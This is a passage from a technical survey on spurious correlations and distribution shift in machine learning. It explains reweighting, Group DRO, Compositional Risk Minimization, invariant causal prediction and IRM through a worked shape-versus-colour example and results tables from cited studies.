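| Waterbirds | 66% | not reported | 83% | 90%, a network trained on balanced data |
| Pneumonia | 37% | 41% | 61% | 50%, guessing |

Reweighting worked better wherever both versions had results. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because there were only 3,510 training photographs. The pneumonia result is much better than ERM's, but Puli and colleagues acknowledge that it is too low for clinical use. Scanners leave traces across the whole image, and other unrecorded factors vary within each hospital, so the border may not capture everything that changes.

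### Bounding the error at test

Yi and colleagues offer a guarantee for any predictor, without requiring exact independence. They define its conditional spurious variation, which for a label and attribute with finitely many values is

$$CSV(f)=\sum_y p(y)\Big[\max_a R_{y,a}(f)-\min_a R_{y,a}(f)\Big]$$

This is the gap between the predictor's highest and lowest risk within a class, averaged over classes. Let $\hat R_{tr}(f)$ be the average loss on the training examples. For every test distribution in their family,

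$$|\hat R_{tr}(f)-R_{te}(f)|\le|\hat R_{tr}(f)-R_{tr}(f)|+CSV(f)$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary error from having a finite sample. The second is large enough to cover the shift because a class's risk is an average of the same group risks before and after it, so the class's risk can't change by more than the gap between the highest and lowest group risks.

In the two-clue example, the colour rule has a risk of 0 in two groups and 1 in the others, so its variation is 1. With unlimited data, the bound guarantees only that its test risk is within 1 of its training risk of 0.1. The shape rule's variation is 0, so its test risk must equal its training risk of 0.25. Random guessing also has a variation of 0, so low variation alone is not enough. Yi and colleagues therefore minimise training loss plus $\lambda$ times the variation. The shape rule has the lower objective if $\lambda$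 is above 0.15, the difference between the two rules' training risks.

The quantity measures differences in loss, not in predictions. A predictor that is independent of the attribute within each class always has zero variation, but a predictor with zero variation can still depend on the attribute within a class.

The error in estimating the variation shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size. If the attribute agrees with the label in 90% of 1,000 images, each of the two small groups has only about 50 images, so the estimate is much less reliable than you would expect from 1,000 images.

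### Group DRO and group balancing

Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises worst-group risk directly, which is the same as minimising worst-case risk if the group shares can take any values. It keeps a weight $v_g$ for each group $g$, with the weights adding up to one. Let $\ell_g$ be the current loss in group $g$ and $\theta$ the network's parameters. Each training step makes two updates:

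$$v_g\leftarrow\frac{v_g\,e^{\eta\ell_g}}{\sum_h v_h\,e^{\eta\ell_h}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\kappa\sum_g v_g\nabla_\theta\ell_g$$

The first moves weight towards groups with high losses, at a speed set by $\eta$. The second is an ordinary training step on the reweighted loss, with step size $\kappa$.

Suppose a network starts by following colour in the two-clue example. If the network didn't change, 20 updates with $\eta=0.1$ and equal starting weights would raise the combined weight of the two groups where colour disagrees with the label from 50% to 88%. The weighted data would then favour predicting the opposite of what colour indicates. A network that did so would fail in the two groups where colour agrees with the label, and the weight would move back to them. If the network follows shape instead, all four groups have the same risk, so the weights stop changing.

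Group balancing would also have found the shape rule, by giving each group a quarter of the weight. The two methods produce different predictors when some groups are harder than others. Suppose that shape indicates the correct class for 90% of images in class 1 but only 60% in class 0. On balanced data, following shape gives the lowest average risk, 0.25, with risks of 0.10 in class 1 and 0.40 in class 0. The lowest possible worst-group risk is 0.31, which a predictor achieves by predicting class 1 for a random 77% of the images whose shape indicates class 1, and class 0 for all others. Its average risk is also 0.31.

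*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares Group DRO with ERM on six standard datasets. It also tests logit correction, which has the same aim as balancing but adjusts the network's output scores to compensate for unequal group frequencies. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction |
|---|---|---|---|
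| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| CelebA | 52.0% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| MetaShift | 63.0% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 68.0% | 57.0% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 61.0% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 33.7% | 35.3% |

Using the recorded attribute adds between 17 and 39 points on the first three datasets, with little difference between the two methods. The gains are smaller or absent on the others, and Group DRO does 11 points worse than ERM on MultiNLI. These results give little reason to prefer Group DRO to a simple correction for group frequencies, though logit correction isn't identical to resampling the groups.

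Group DRO also needs enough examples in each group to estimate that group's loss reliably. If the attribute is a photograph's border, most groups contain a single image, and Puli and colleagues point out that the method then encourages the network to memorise its training data.

### When minority groups hold very few examples

Experiments on these methods often include many minority examples in the validation set, the held-out data used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, removed this advantage by using small image datasets with a very strong association between label and attribute, and keeping that association in the validation data.

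One study compared five ways of correcting a network that already relied on the attribute. Two were Group DRO and a method that retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set. The other three came from research on explaining networks' decisions. One of these, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), finds small changes to an image that would reverse the network's decision and adds the altered images to the training data.

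The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. This makes sense if the difficulty is a shortage of examples. Reweighting can make five images count as much as 500, but a network can still memorise the five, whereas CFKD adds new images. There is reason for caution about the ranking, because Group DRO is normally used from the start of training but was used here to repair a network that had already been trained, and because Bender was also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD.

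Delzer and Bender also found that the shortage made model selection unreliable. If a group has five validation images and a network's true accuracy on it is 75%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 19 percentage points. With 50 images it is still 6 points, so choosing between two settings that differ by 5 points would be close to guessing. Average validation accuracy is far more precise, but selecting on it would favour the colour rule. Reweighting the validation set doesn't solve the problem, because the formula for effective sample size applies there too. At 99% agreement, 200 validation images have an effective sample size of about eight.

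Most of the methods also needed group labels, which are often missing. Delzer and Bender tried inferring them automatically from patterns in the network's explanations, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal.

### Predicting for a group that never occurs in training

If the training data contain no examples of a group, overlap fails, so reweighting can't help and there is no loss on that group for Group DRO to use. Any prediction for the group must rely on an assumption about how its inputs relate to those of the other groups.

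Mahajan and colleagues assume that label and attribute contribute separately to the logarithm of the input's probability density:

$$p(x\mid y,a)=\frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\exp\big(-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)\big)$$

The functions $E_1$ and $E_2$, called energies, can be arbitrarily complicated, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The assumption excludes any term that depends on $y$ and $a$ jointly in a way that varies with $x$.

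Suppose that the training data contain no waterbirds on land. Under the assumption,

$$\log p(x\mid \text{waterbird, land})=\log p(x\mid \text{waterbird, water})+\log p(x\mid \text{landbird, land})-\log p(x\mid \text{landbird, water})+\text{constant}$$

The energies on the right combine to give exactly those of the missing group. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where the label shifts the first coordinate and the attribute shifts the second, so three clusters centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1) imply a fourth centred on (−1, −1).

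With only three groups, the assumption can't be checked, because some choice of energies always fits three densities exactly. It would be false if waterbirds had a different posture on land, so that the bird's appearance depended on the combination of bird type and background. Someone has to judge whether such interactions are small enough to ignore.

Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) trains a classifier to predict label and attribute together, without modelling the images themselves. The score for each group is the sum of a label term, an attribute term, an adjustment for the group's frequency in training, and a constant specific to that group. CRM then replaces the training frequencies with those expected at test, or with equal ones if those are unknown, and recalculates the constants from the training inputs, including one for the missing group. Summing the probabilities over attribute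 values gives a prediction of the label. The resulting probabilities are exactly correct if the additive assumption holds, the classifier is perfect on the training distribution, and the test frequencies are right.

To test this, Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of five datasets, but left it in the test data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the choice of group removed.

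| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM | CRM, no group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO lost 45 points on Waterbirds when a group was removed, which left it no better than ERM. CRM did best on all five datasets, although its lead over logit correction was small on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Without the recalculated constants, CRM's accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 55.7%. CRM's 16-point loss on MultiNLI suggests that the additive assumption fits that dataset less well, or that the classifier was further from perfect.

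The assumption becomes more useful as the number of attributes grows. CRM can handle a missing group if the group's list of attribute values, coded as zeros and ones, is a weighted sum of the training groups' lists, with weights that add up to one. The weights can be negative, as in the waterbird example. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the additive assumption alone does not make any other groups predictable. In the earlier case of ten binary attributes and 2,048 groups, 12 groups are enough to reach all the others if they consist of one starting group and the 11 that differ from it in a single respect. CRM led the next-best method by 28.9 points in a version of CelebA with five attributes, including the label, and by 14 points in the version with two.

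## What can several training environments supply instead?

Datasets often record where each example came from, such as the hospital that took the scan, but not the attribute. Suppose the training images in the two-clue example come from two environments of equal size. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. Colour agrees 90% of the time in environment A and 80% in environment B. We can then compare how well each clue predicts the label in the two environments.

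| What we know about an image | Probability of class 1 in A | Probability of class 1 in B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 50% |
| shape indicates class 1 | 75% | 75% |
| colour indicates class 1 | 90% | 80% |
| both indicate class 1 | 96% | 92% |
| shape indicates class 1, colour class 0 | 25% | 43% |

Shape is the only clue with a constant relation to the label, so a learner that looks for constant relations would find it without anyone naming colour as the attribute. The learner still has to assume that a relation that held in both training environments will also hold at test time.

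Pooling the two datasets discards this information. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images, and ERM learns a classifier that relies on it. Minimising the higher of the two training risks also produces a classifier that relies on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, minimising the higher risk amounts to ERM on some weighted mixture of the environments.

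### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians had already used the idea to look for causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the observation that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same when something interferes with the other variables. In the linear version, they assume that for some set $S^*$ of features, every environment $e$ satisfies

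$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e$$

where $\gamma^*$ is non-zero only for features in $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment. The features themselves can have any distribution. In a linear system without hidden common causes, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as the differences between environments don't act directly on $Y$.

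Their method, invariant causal prediction, has two steps:

1. For every subset $S$ of the features, test whether a regression of $Y$ on $S$ has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment.
2. Return the features that belong to every subset the test did not reject.

One version of the test fits a single regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the mean and variance of its errors differ between environments. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the set $\hat S$ that the method returns satisfies

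$$\Pr(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds because, unless the test rejects $S^*$, $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection can't contain anything outside $S^*$. This needs no assumption about how the environments differ. If they differ too little, the method returns fewer features, and with only one environment it returns none.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the intervention experiments than in the observational data, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. After accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference. The method would therefore return YPL273W, unless another set that passes the test omits it.

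In the two-clue example, however, the method returns no features. Shape passes the test, but so does the empty set, because half of the images belong to class 1 in both environments, and the two sets have no feature in common. The same happens whenever the environments differ only by a correlation shift, which keeps the label frequencies fixed. The method can find shape only if those frequencies change. If shapes cause labels, as in Colored MNIST, and 60% of the shapes in environment B indicate class 1, then 55% of B's images belong to class 1. The empty set then fails, and shape is the only set that passes.

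Peters and colleagues give conditions under which the method finds every direct cause in a linear system with normally distributed noise. One condition is that each feature has an experiment that sets only that feature, to a value other than its usual mean. Two environments are also enough if the noise in every feature changes by a random amount between them. For some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right direct cause is almost always enough.

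Someone with only one dataset can also create environments by splitting it. A random split provides no information because the resulting environments have the same distribution. A split that depends on the label or its effects can break the relation that was supposed to be constant. Peters and colleagues show that it is safe to split on a variable that the label doesn't influence, such as one fixed before the label came about.

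### Learning the features as well

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features already give more than a million. For images, the subsets wouldn't mean much anyway, because no fixed set of pixels is the shape of a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning the features and the invariance together. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the input, and a classifier $w$ that makes a prediction from them. It then solves

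$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a bilevel optimisation problem. Its constraint requires the shared classifier to predict at least as well in each training environment as any other classifier using the same features. Among the pairs of features and classifier that meet this constraint, IRM picks the one with the lowest total risk across the training environments.

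If $\Phi$ extracts colour, the best classifier in environment A gives a probability of 90% to the class that colour indicates, while the best in B gives it 80%, so no classifier is best in both. If $\Phi$ extracts shape, the best classifier in both environments gives a probability of 75% to the class that shape indicates. If $\Phi$ discards everything, one classifier is again best in both, giving each class 50%, but its risk is higher than with shape, so IRM selects shape.

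This works only if the loss depends on the predicted probabilities. If the loss just counts mistakes, the classifier that uses colour is best in both environments and has the lower total risk, so IRM would select it.

For common losses such as squared error, the constraint amounts to requiring that the average label for each value of the features be the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction asks for more, because the errors must have the same distribution too. Arjovsky and colleagues show the difference with a system in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

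$$X_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y=X_1+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+\varepsilon_2$$

The variance of $\varepsilon_2$ is 1. The other two noise terms have a variance of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, but regressing $Y$ on both features gives coefficients of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. IRM accepts $X_1$, but invariant causal prediction rejects it because the variance of the errors doubles.

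### The practical penalty

Checking the constraint exactly would mean training a new classifier in every environment each time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that is easy to compute. In this version, IRMv1, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier just multiplies it by a number $w$, which is fixed at 1:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

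The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the risk in that environment. The setting $\lambda$ determines the weight of the penalty for a nonzero derivative, relative to the ordinary risk.

The penalty is easy to work out in the two-clue example if we code the classes as −1 and 1 and use half the squared error as the loss. Suppose that the predictor outputs $c$ when a clue indicates class 1 and $-c$ when it indicates class 0. If the clue agrees with the label at rate $q$, the derivative is

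$$c\,\big(c-(2q-1)\big)$$

For shape, $2q-1$ is 0.5 in both environments, so setting $c=0.5$ makes both penalties zero. For colour, making both penalties zero would require $c$ to be 0.8 in environment A and 0.6 in B. With the compromise $c=0.7$, each derivative has a size of 0.07, so their squares add up to only 0.0098. This colour rule has a total risk of 0.51, compared with 0.75 for shape. The objective is therefore lower for shape only if $\lambda$ is above about 25.

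On Colored MNIST, whose training environments have these same agreement rates, Arjovsky and colleagues reported the following accuracies in 2019.

| Predictor | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 removed most of the reliance on colour, and its accuracy came within about six percentage points of that of a network given no colour information. The gap between IRMv1's training and test accuracy suggests that it still used colour a little.

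The comparison was not quite fair. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings using accuracy in the test environment as well as in training, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues gave both methods random settings from the same range, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But selecting the IRMv1 network with the best training objective would have yielded one that did notably worse at test than a predictor that always outputs 0.

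Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching the distribution of features within each class across environments could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as their own method does, because the digits and the label frequencies don't change. They expect matching to fail where the digits themselves are distributed differently across environments.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" also reports simulations with three environments and 20 features, half of them causes of the outcome and half effects. IRM estimated the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM in every variation, usually by orders of magnitude. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the true causes, a consequence of its guarantee against including false ones.

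### How many environments the linear case needs

Two environments are enough to show that colour is unreliable because it is the only attribute whose correlation with the label changes. When several attributes change, a combination of them can look constant even though each one varies. Suppose that belonging to class 1 raises two attributes by 2 and 1 on average in one hospital, and by 1 and 2 in another, with the same noise in both. The sum of the attributes rises by 3 in both hospitals, so it looks like a core feature. But in a third hospital, where class 1 lowers the attributes by 1 and 2, the sum falls by 3. Training data from all three hospitals would rule out the sum and every other weighted combination of the two attributes.

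*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a general version for classification. The paper calls attributes "environmental features" and writes their number as $d_e$. It assumes that the representation is a linear function of the environmental and core features, and that the environments differ in a non-degenerate way, so a repeated environment doesn't count. If there are more than $d_e$ environments and a single classifier is optimal in all of them, the predictor either doesn't depend on the environmental features or doesn't depend on the input at all. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, a predictor that uses environmental features can meet the same condition and have a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, in which case IRM would select it.

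Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a result for linear regression that requires a different number of environments. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ independent quantities, the theorem requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied environments. For 10 dimensions, that means more than 7 environments if the representation keeps five quantities, and more than 19 if it keeps one. They call the theorem pessimistic because two environments had been enough on Colored MNIST.

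More environments may not help when the representation is nonlinear. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a predictor that comes close to minimising the IRMv1 objective and performs almost like the invariant predictor in training, but does no better than ERM in environments far from the training data. Kamath and colleagues explain that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. A flexible network could use shape on images that resemble its training images and colour on all others, and the second half of this rule would not affect the penalty. This can't happen in the two-clue example, where the same four combinations of clues occur in training and at test.

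### A zero penalty without invariance

IRMv1 can also fail with only one attribute and unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues studied a version of the two-clue example in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The table shows what three predictors output when shape indicates class 1, and their losses as colour's agreement with the label changes. The third has the lowest training loss of all predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty.

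| Predictor | Output, colour indicates class 1 | Output, colour indicates class 0 | Loss at 80% | Loss at 75% | Loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The third predictor depends on colour even more than ERM does, and has the highest loss of the three when colour reverses. It escapes the penalty because the IRMv1 penalty only measures whether scaling all the predictions by the same number would reduce the loss. In the environment with 80% agreement, the average label when both clues indicate class 1 is 0.95, so an output of 0.96 is slightly too confident. When the clues disagree, the average is 0.38, so an output of 0.29 is not confident enough, and the two errors cancel. The full version of IRM allows any classifier $w$, including one that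 corrects the two cases separately, so it would rule out this predictor and select the one that uses shape.

Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues prove that a predictor with zero penalty in any two environments of this family has zero penalty in all of them. IRMv1 still selects the same bad predictor however many environments there are, as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. Raising $\lambda$ makes things worse, because it moves the solution from ERM's predictor towards the third one.

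All three predictors follow shape when the clues disagree, so they make the same decisions, and the damage is to their probabilities rather than their accuracy. Kamath and colleagues also show that IRMv1 does find shape at the agreement rates of the original Colored MNIST. When they trained networks on images with the new rates, IRMv1's test loss was about as bad as ERM's, although the theory had predicted that it would be worse. They suggest that this is partly because a network has to learn to separate digit from colour. The gap between IRMv1 and ERM became clearer when they gave the network the two separately.

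Even full IRM can select the wrong predictor when two are invariant. In another of their examples, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between −1/6 and 1/3 across environments. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, although its loss can rise to almost 0.50 in other environments, which is slightly worse than the first predictor's.

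Whether invariance in training carries over to new environments depends on how the environments are related. Kamath and colleagues prove that it can fail even with infinitely many training environments if the distributions are only assumed to vary continuously. Shape's agreement with the label might stay at 75% in every hospital we sample and start to fall just beyond them. They get a positive result by assuming that the probabilities are analytic functions of whatever varies, so their values over any small range determine their values everywhere. If there are also finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments give full IRM all the information it needs. Colour's agreement rate in the two-clue example meets the analyticity assumption, but real hospitals may not.

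With finite samples, the exact constraint is too strict, because chance differences between datasets can rule out every prediction except the constant one.

### Why classification needs overlapping core features

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that no method can guarantee success in linear classification if the core features of test inputs can fall outside the range covered by the training environments together. Values of the core features may become more or less common at test, but each value must be possible in at least one training environment. Linear regression doesn't need this condition.

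The difference arises because labels give more information about the rule in regression than in classification. Suppose there are two core features, and training examples lie close to (1, 1) in class 1 and close to (−1, −1) in class 0. The rules "the first feature is positive" and "the second feature is positive" are both right on every training example in every environment. They disagree at (2, −1), and nothing in the training data favours either. In regression, the label is a number that changes with each feature, so small variations around the two points are enough to determine both coefficients, and the fitted linear function can then be used far from the training data.

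Overlapping core features may still not be enough if those features determine the label completely. Suppose that the core feature $z$ is 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, and that the attribute $b$ is 0.5 or −0.5 in training. A predictor that uses the sign of $z+b$ is right on every training example, since $b$ is too small to change the sign. It is therefore optimal in each environment and satisfies IRM's constraint, but the predictor fails if $b$ can be −5 at test time.

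An information bottleneck is a constraint or penalty that discourages a representation from carrying more information than the prediction requires. In this example, $z+b$ takes four values in training and $z$ takes only two, so the bottleneck favours $z$. It therefore discourages using an attribute that invariance alone would allow. It can't help with the points near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the missing information concerns the core features. It also isn't needed under correlation shift with overlap, because a rule that is right on every possible training input remains right when only the group shares change.

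### When the environments are too similar

Real environments may differ less than A and B do. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one and 88% in the other, the best compromise would be $c=0.78$, and each squared derivative would be about 0.00024. That is 20 times smaller than before, so $\lambda$ would have to be correspondingly larger.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, identify a related weakness. They prove that if the total training risk is at most $\delta$, then in every training environment

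$$\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\,\Phi)\right)^2\le 2L\delta$$

where $L$ limits how fast the derivative changes as $w$ changes. To see why, imagine adjusting $w$ to reduce the risk. A steep slope that can't flatten quickly leads to a large drop, but risk can't fall below zero. If the risk is already close to zero, the slope must be small.

A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. Yoshida and Slavakis argue that this is likely when the environments are very similar and attributes predict the label well in all of them, and that the problem is worse in networks with more parameters than they need. The bound is not very informative for the two-clue example, where the shape indicates the wrong label in a quarter of the images and no rule based on the two clues has a risk near zero. But a large network can still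 reach a low training risk by memorising individual images.

Yoshida and Slavakis address this by simulating environments more extreme than the real ones. They square the derivative for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty an average over the data. The penalties of two environments can then be combined with weights that sum to one but may be negative. With the shape rule at $c=0.5$, the new penalty is 0.19 in both A and B. With the colour rule at $c=0.7$, it is 0.18 in A and 0.32 in B. Giving A a weight of −1 and B a weight of 2 leaves shape's penalty at 0.19 and raises colour's to 0.46, as if there were a further environment in which colour was less reliable. Unlike IRMv1's penalty, the new one isn't zero for the shape rule, so it also pushes the predictor away from the best probabilities. They report better accuracy than existing versions of IRM on synthetic data and four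 image datasets.

The extrapolation still depends on some difference between A and B. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue that the theory behind invariance methods usually assumes "sufficient and diverse" training environments, meaning that together they contain every possible combination of core and environmental features. Real projects rarely have such environments, they argue, and nobody can check the assumption with only a few. They offer the lack of such environments as one explanation for why these methods haven't consistently beaten ERM on standard benchmarks.

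Vuong and colleagues also distinguish sufficient conditions for generalisation from necessary ones. A predictor that is optimal in every training environment will generalise if the environments are diverse in their sense, if its representation depends only on the core features, or if it remains optimal under every change to the inputs that preserves the core features. Generalisation requires the representation to keep all the information about the core features, and they argue that methods which force representations to match across environments can destroy some of it.

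Their analysis assumes that a predictor exists which is optimal in every environment. This is plausible for photographs of birds, where the input determines the label, but false in the two-clue example. Both environments there contain all four combinations of shape and colour, so they count as diverse. But the best prediction for an image with conflicting clues differs between A and B, and the shape rule isn't optimal in either.

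### Checking a model after training

Environments can also help to examine a model that somebody else has already trained. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a measure called the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio. It requires data from at least three environments, one of which serves as a reference. For each feature $j$ and each other environment $e$, they replace the feature's value with one drawn at random from the reference environment and record the average size of the change in the model's output, $C_j(e)$. The ratio is

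$$NSR_j=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_e[C_j(e)]}{\big(\mathrm{Mean}_e[C_j(e)]\big)^2}$$

They assume that the core features have the same distribution in every environment, while the average level of the attributes differs, for example because scanners are calibrated differently. Replacing a core feature then has the same average effect in every environment, so its ratio is zero. Replacing an attribute has a larger effect the further an environment is from the reference. In a linear model, a feature's weight multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels, so the measure detects an attribute even if the model gives it little weight. For linear systems, Vlontzos and colleagues prove that the ratio is zero for every core feature the model uses and positive for every attribute it uses.

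They are unusually specific about when the method fails:

- With two environments, or with several at equal distances from the reference, every feature has a ratio of zero.
- If the shifts are small compared with the noise, the ratio shrinks with their fourth power, so halving the shifts divides it by about 16.
- If a feature is a mixture of core feature and attribute, the ratio shrinks with the fourth power of the attribute's share.
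- If the core features' own distribution changes, as when hospitals treat patients of different ages, the method can mistake them for attributes.

These conditions differ from those of the other methods. If three environments shift an attribute by 1, −1 and 0, with the last as the reference, IRM and invariant causal prediction can detect the attribute but the new ratio can't. With shifts of −1, 1 and 1, the ratio detects it, but IRM's penalty is not expected to. In simulations of this second case, the ratio ranked every attribute above every core feature. IRM ranked a randomly chosen attribute above a randomly chosen core feature 87% of the time, which is still well above chance.

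The evidence from real data is weaker. On bicycle-hire data, the best versions of the method had a precision of 0.75 among the seven features they ranked as most likely to be causal. But Vlontzos and colleagues counted eight of the twelve features as causal, so a random ranking would average 0.67. On wine data, the best precision was 0.57, compared with an average of 0.55 for a random ranking. The bicycle data also violate the method's main assumption, because temperature is one of the causal features and its average differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments.

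The method would not detect colour in the two-clue example even with a third environment. Each colour appears in half of the images in every environment, and only the association between colour and label changes. In a model that adds separate contributions from shape and colour, replacing the colour has the same average effect in every environment, so the ratio is zero for both clues.

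## How many environments and samples, and how much computation, are needed?

A learner with unlimited data and computing time can identify the core features by comparing environments. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how much of each a learner needs.

### A model with many attributes

In their main model, each input consists of $d$ numbers. The core features occupy $k$ dimensions and the attributes occupy the other $d-k$. In environment $e$,

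$$Y=w\cdot X_{core}+\varepsilon,\qquad X_{attr}=\mu_e Y+\eta$$

where $w$ is a fixed vector of length 1. The core features and both noise terms have the same normal (Gaussian) distributions everywhere. Only $\mu_e$, which lists how strongly each attribute follows the label, differs between environments. This is a correlation shift like the one in the two-clue example, but with a numerical label and many attributes.

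A core feature can be a weighted combination of measurements, such as a sum in which the attribute's effect cancels out. The learner therefore has to find a subspace (a set of directions in the input), not just a list of measurements.

Zhou and colleagues measure the diversity of the environments by a number $\gamma$. For each value of the core features, they compute every attribute's average in each environment and take the largest gap between environments. They then square this gap, average it over the core features and take the square root. In the model above, the result is simply the largest difference in any one attribute's coefficient:

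$$\gamma=\max_{e,e',j}|\mu_{e,j}-\mu_{e',j}|$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, all environments have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. Every subspace then has a constant relation to the label, so comparing environments can't rule any of them out. More data would only help estimate that one distribution more precisely. In the two-clue example, comparing environments couldn't rule out colour if it agreed with the label 90% of the time in both.

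### Enough environments to expose every attribute

Even a large $\gamma$ is not enough when there are several attributes, because a combination of them can look like a core feature. The sum of two attributes did so in the earlier hospital example.

To rule out every such combination, the differences between the environments' coefficient vectors must span all $d-k$ attribute dimensions. Zhou and colleagues state this as a condition on the matrix

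$$\mathcal{F}=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top$$

If the differences between environments have rank $d-k$, the training distributions determine the core subspace, except at unusual coefficient values where effects cancel exactly. Every difference between two environments is a linear combination of differences from the first environment, so the rank can't exceed the number of environments minus one. The condition therefore requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same number as in the earlier theorem on IRM for linear classifiers. With 20 dimensions and four core features, that is at least 17 environments.

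Fewer environments can be enough if each core feature is a single measurement and the learner is built to use that fact. It then only has to compare sets of measurements, and two environments are generally enough if every attribute's coefficient differs between them. In the hospital example, the misleading sum would not be a candidate, because such a learner never adds measurements together.

### How much data the comparison takes

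The sample size at which recovery becomes possible, per environment, is

$$n^*=C\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. The product $k(d-k)$ is the number of parameters needed to specify a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. The constant $C$ depends on the noise and on how the environments differ.

Zhou and colleagues prove that with more than $2n^*$ examples per environment, some estimator has an expected squared error of at most a constant times $k(d-k)/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$. With fewer than $n^*/2$ examples per environment, every estimator has a large error on some distribution in the model, regardless of how much computation it uses.

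For $d=20$ and $k=4$, the product $k(d-k)$ is 64. With 17 environments, $n^*$ is about $24C$ when $\gamma=0.4$ and $94C$ when $\gamma=0.2$, so halving the diversity $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed. Nobody knows $C$ in practice, so the formula is more useful for comparisons like this than for planning a study.

The square appears for the same reason as in ordinary statistics, where detecting a difference half as large takes about four times the data. In the two-clue example, suppose we want the difference in colour's agreement rate between two environments to be three standard errors. This takes 225 images from each environment if the rates are 90% and 80%, and about 4,400 if they are 90% and 88%.

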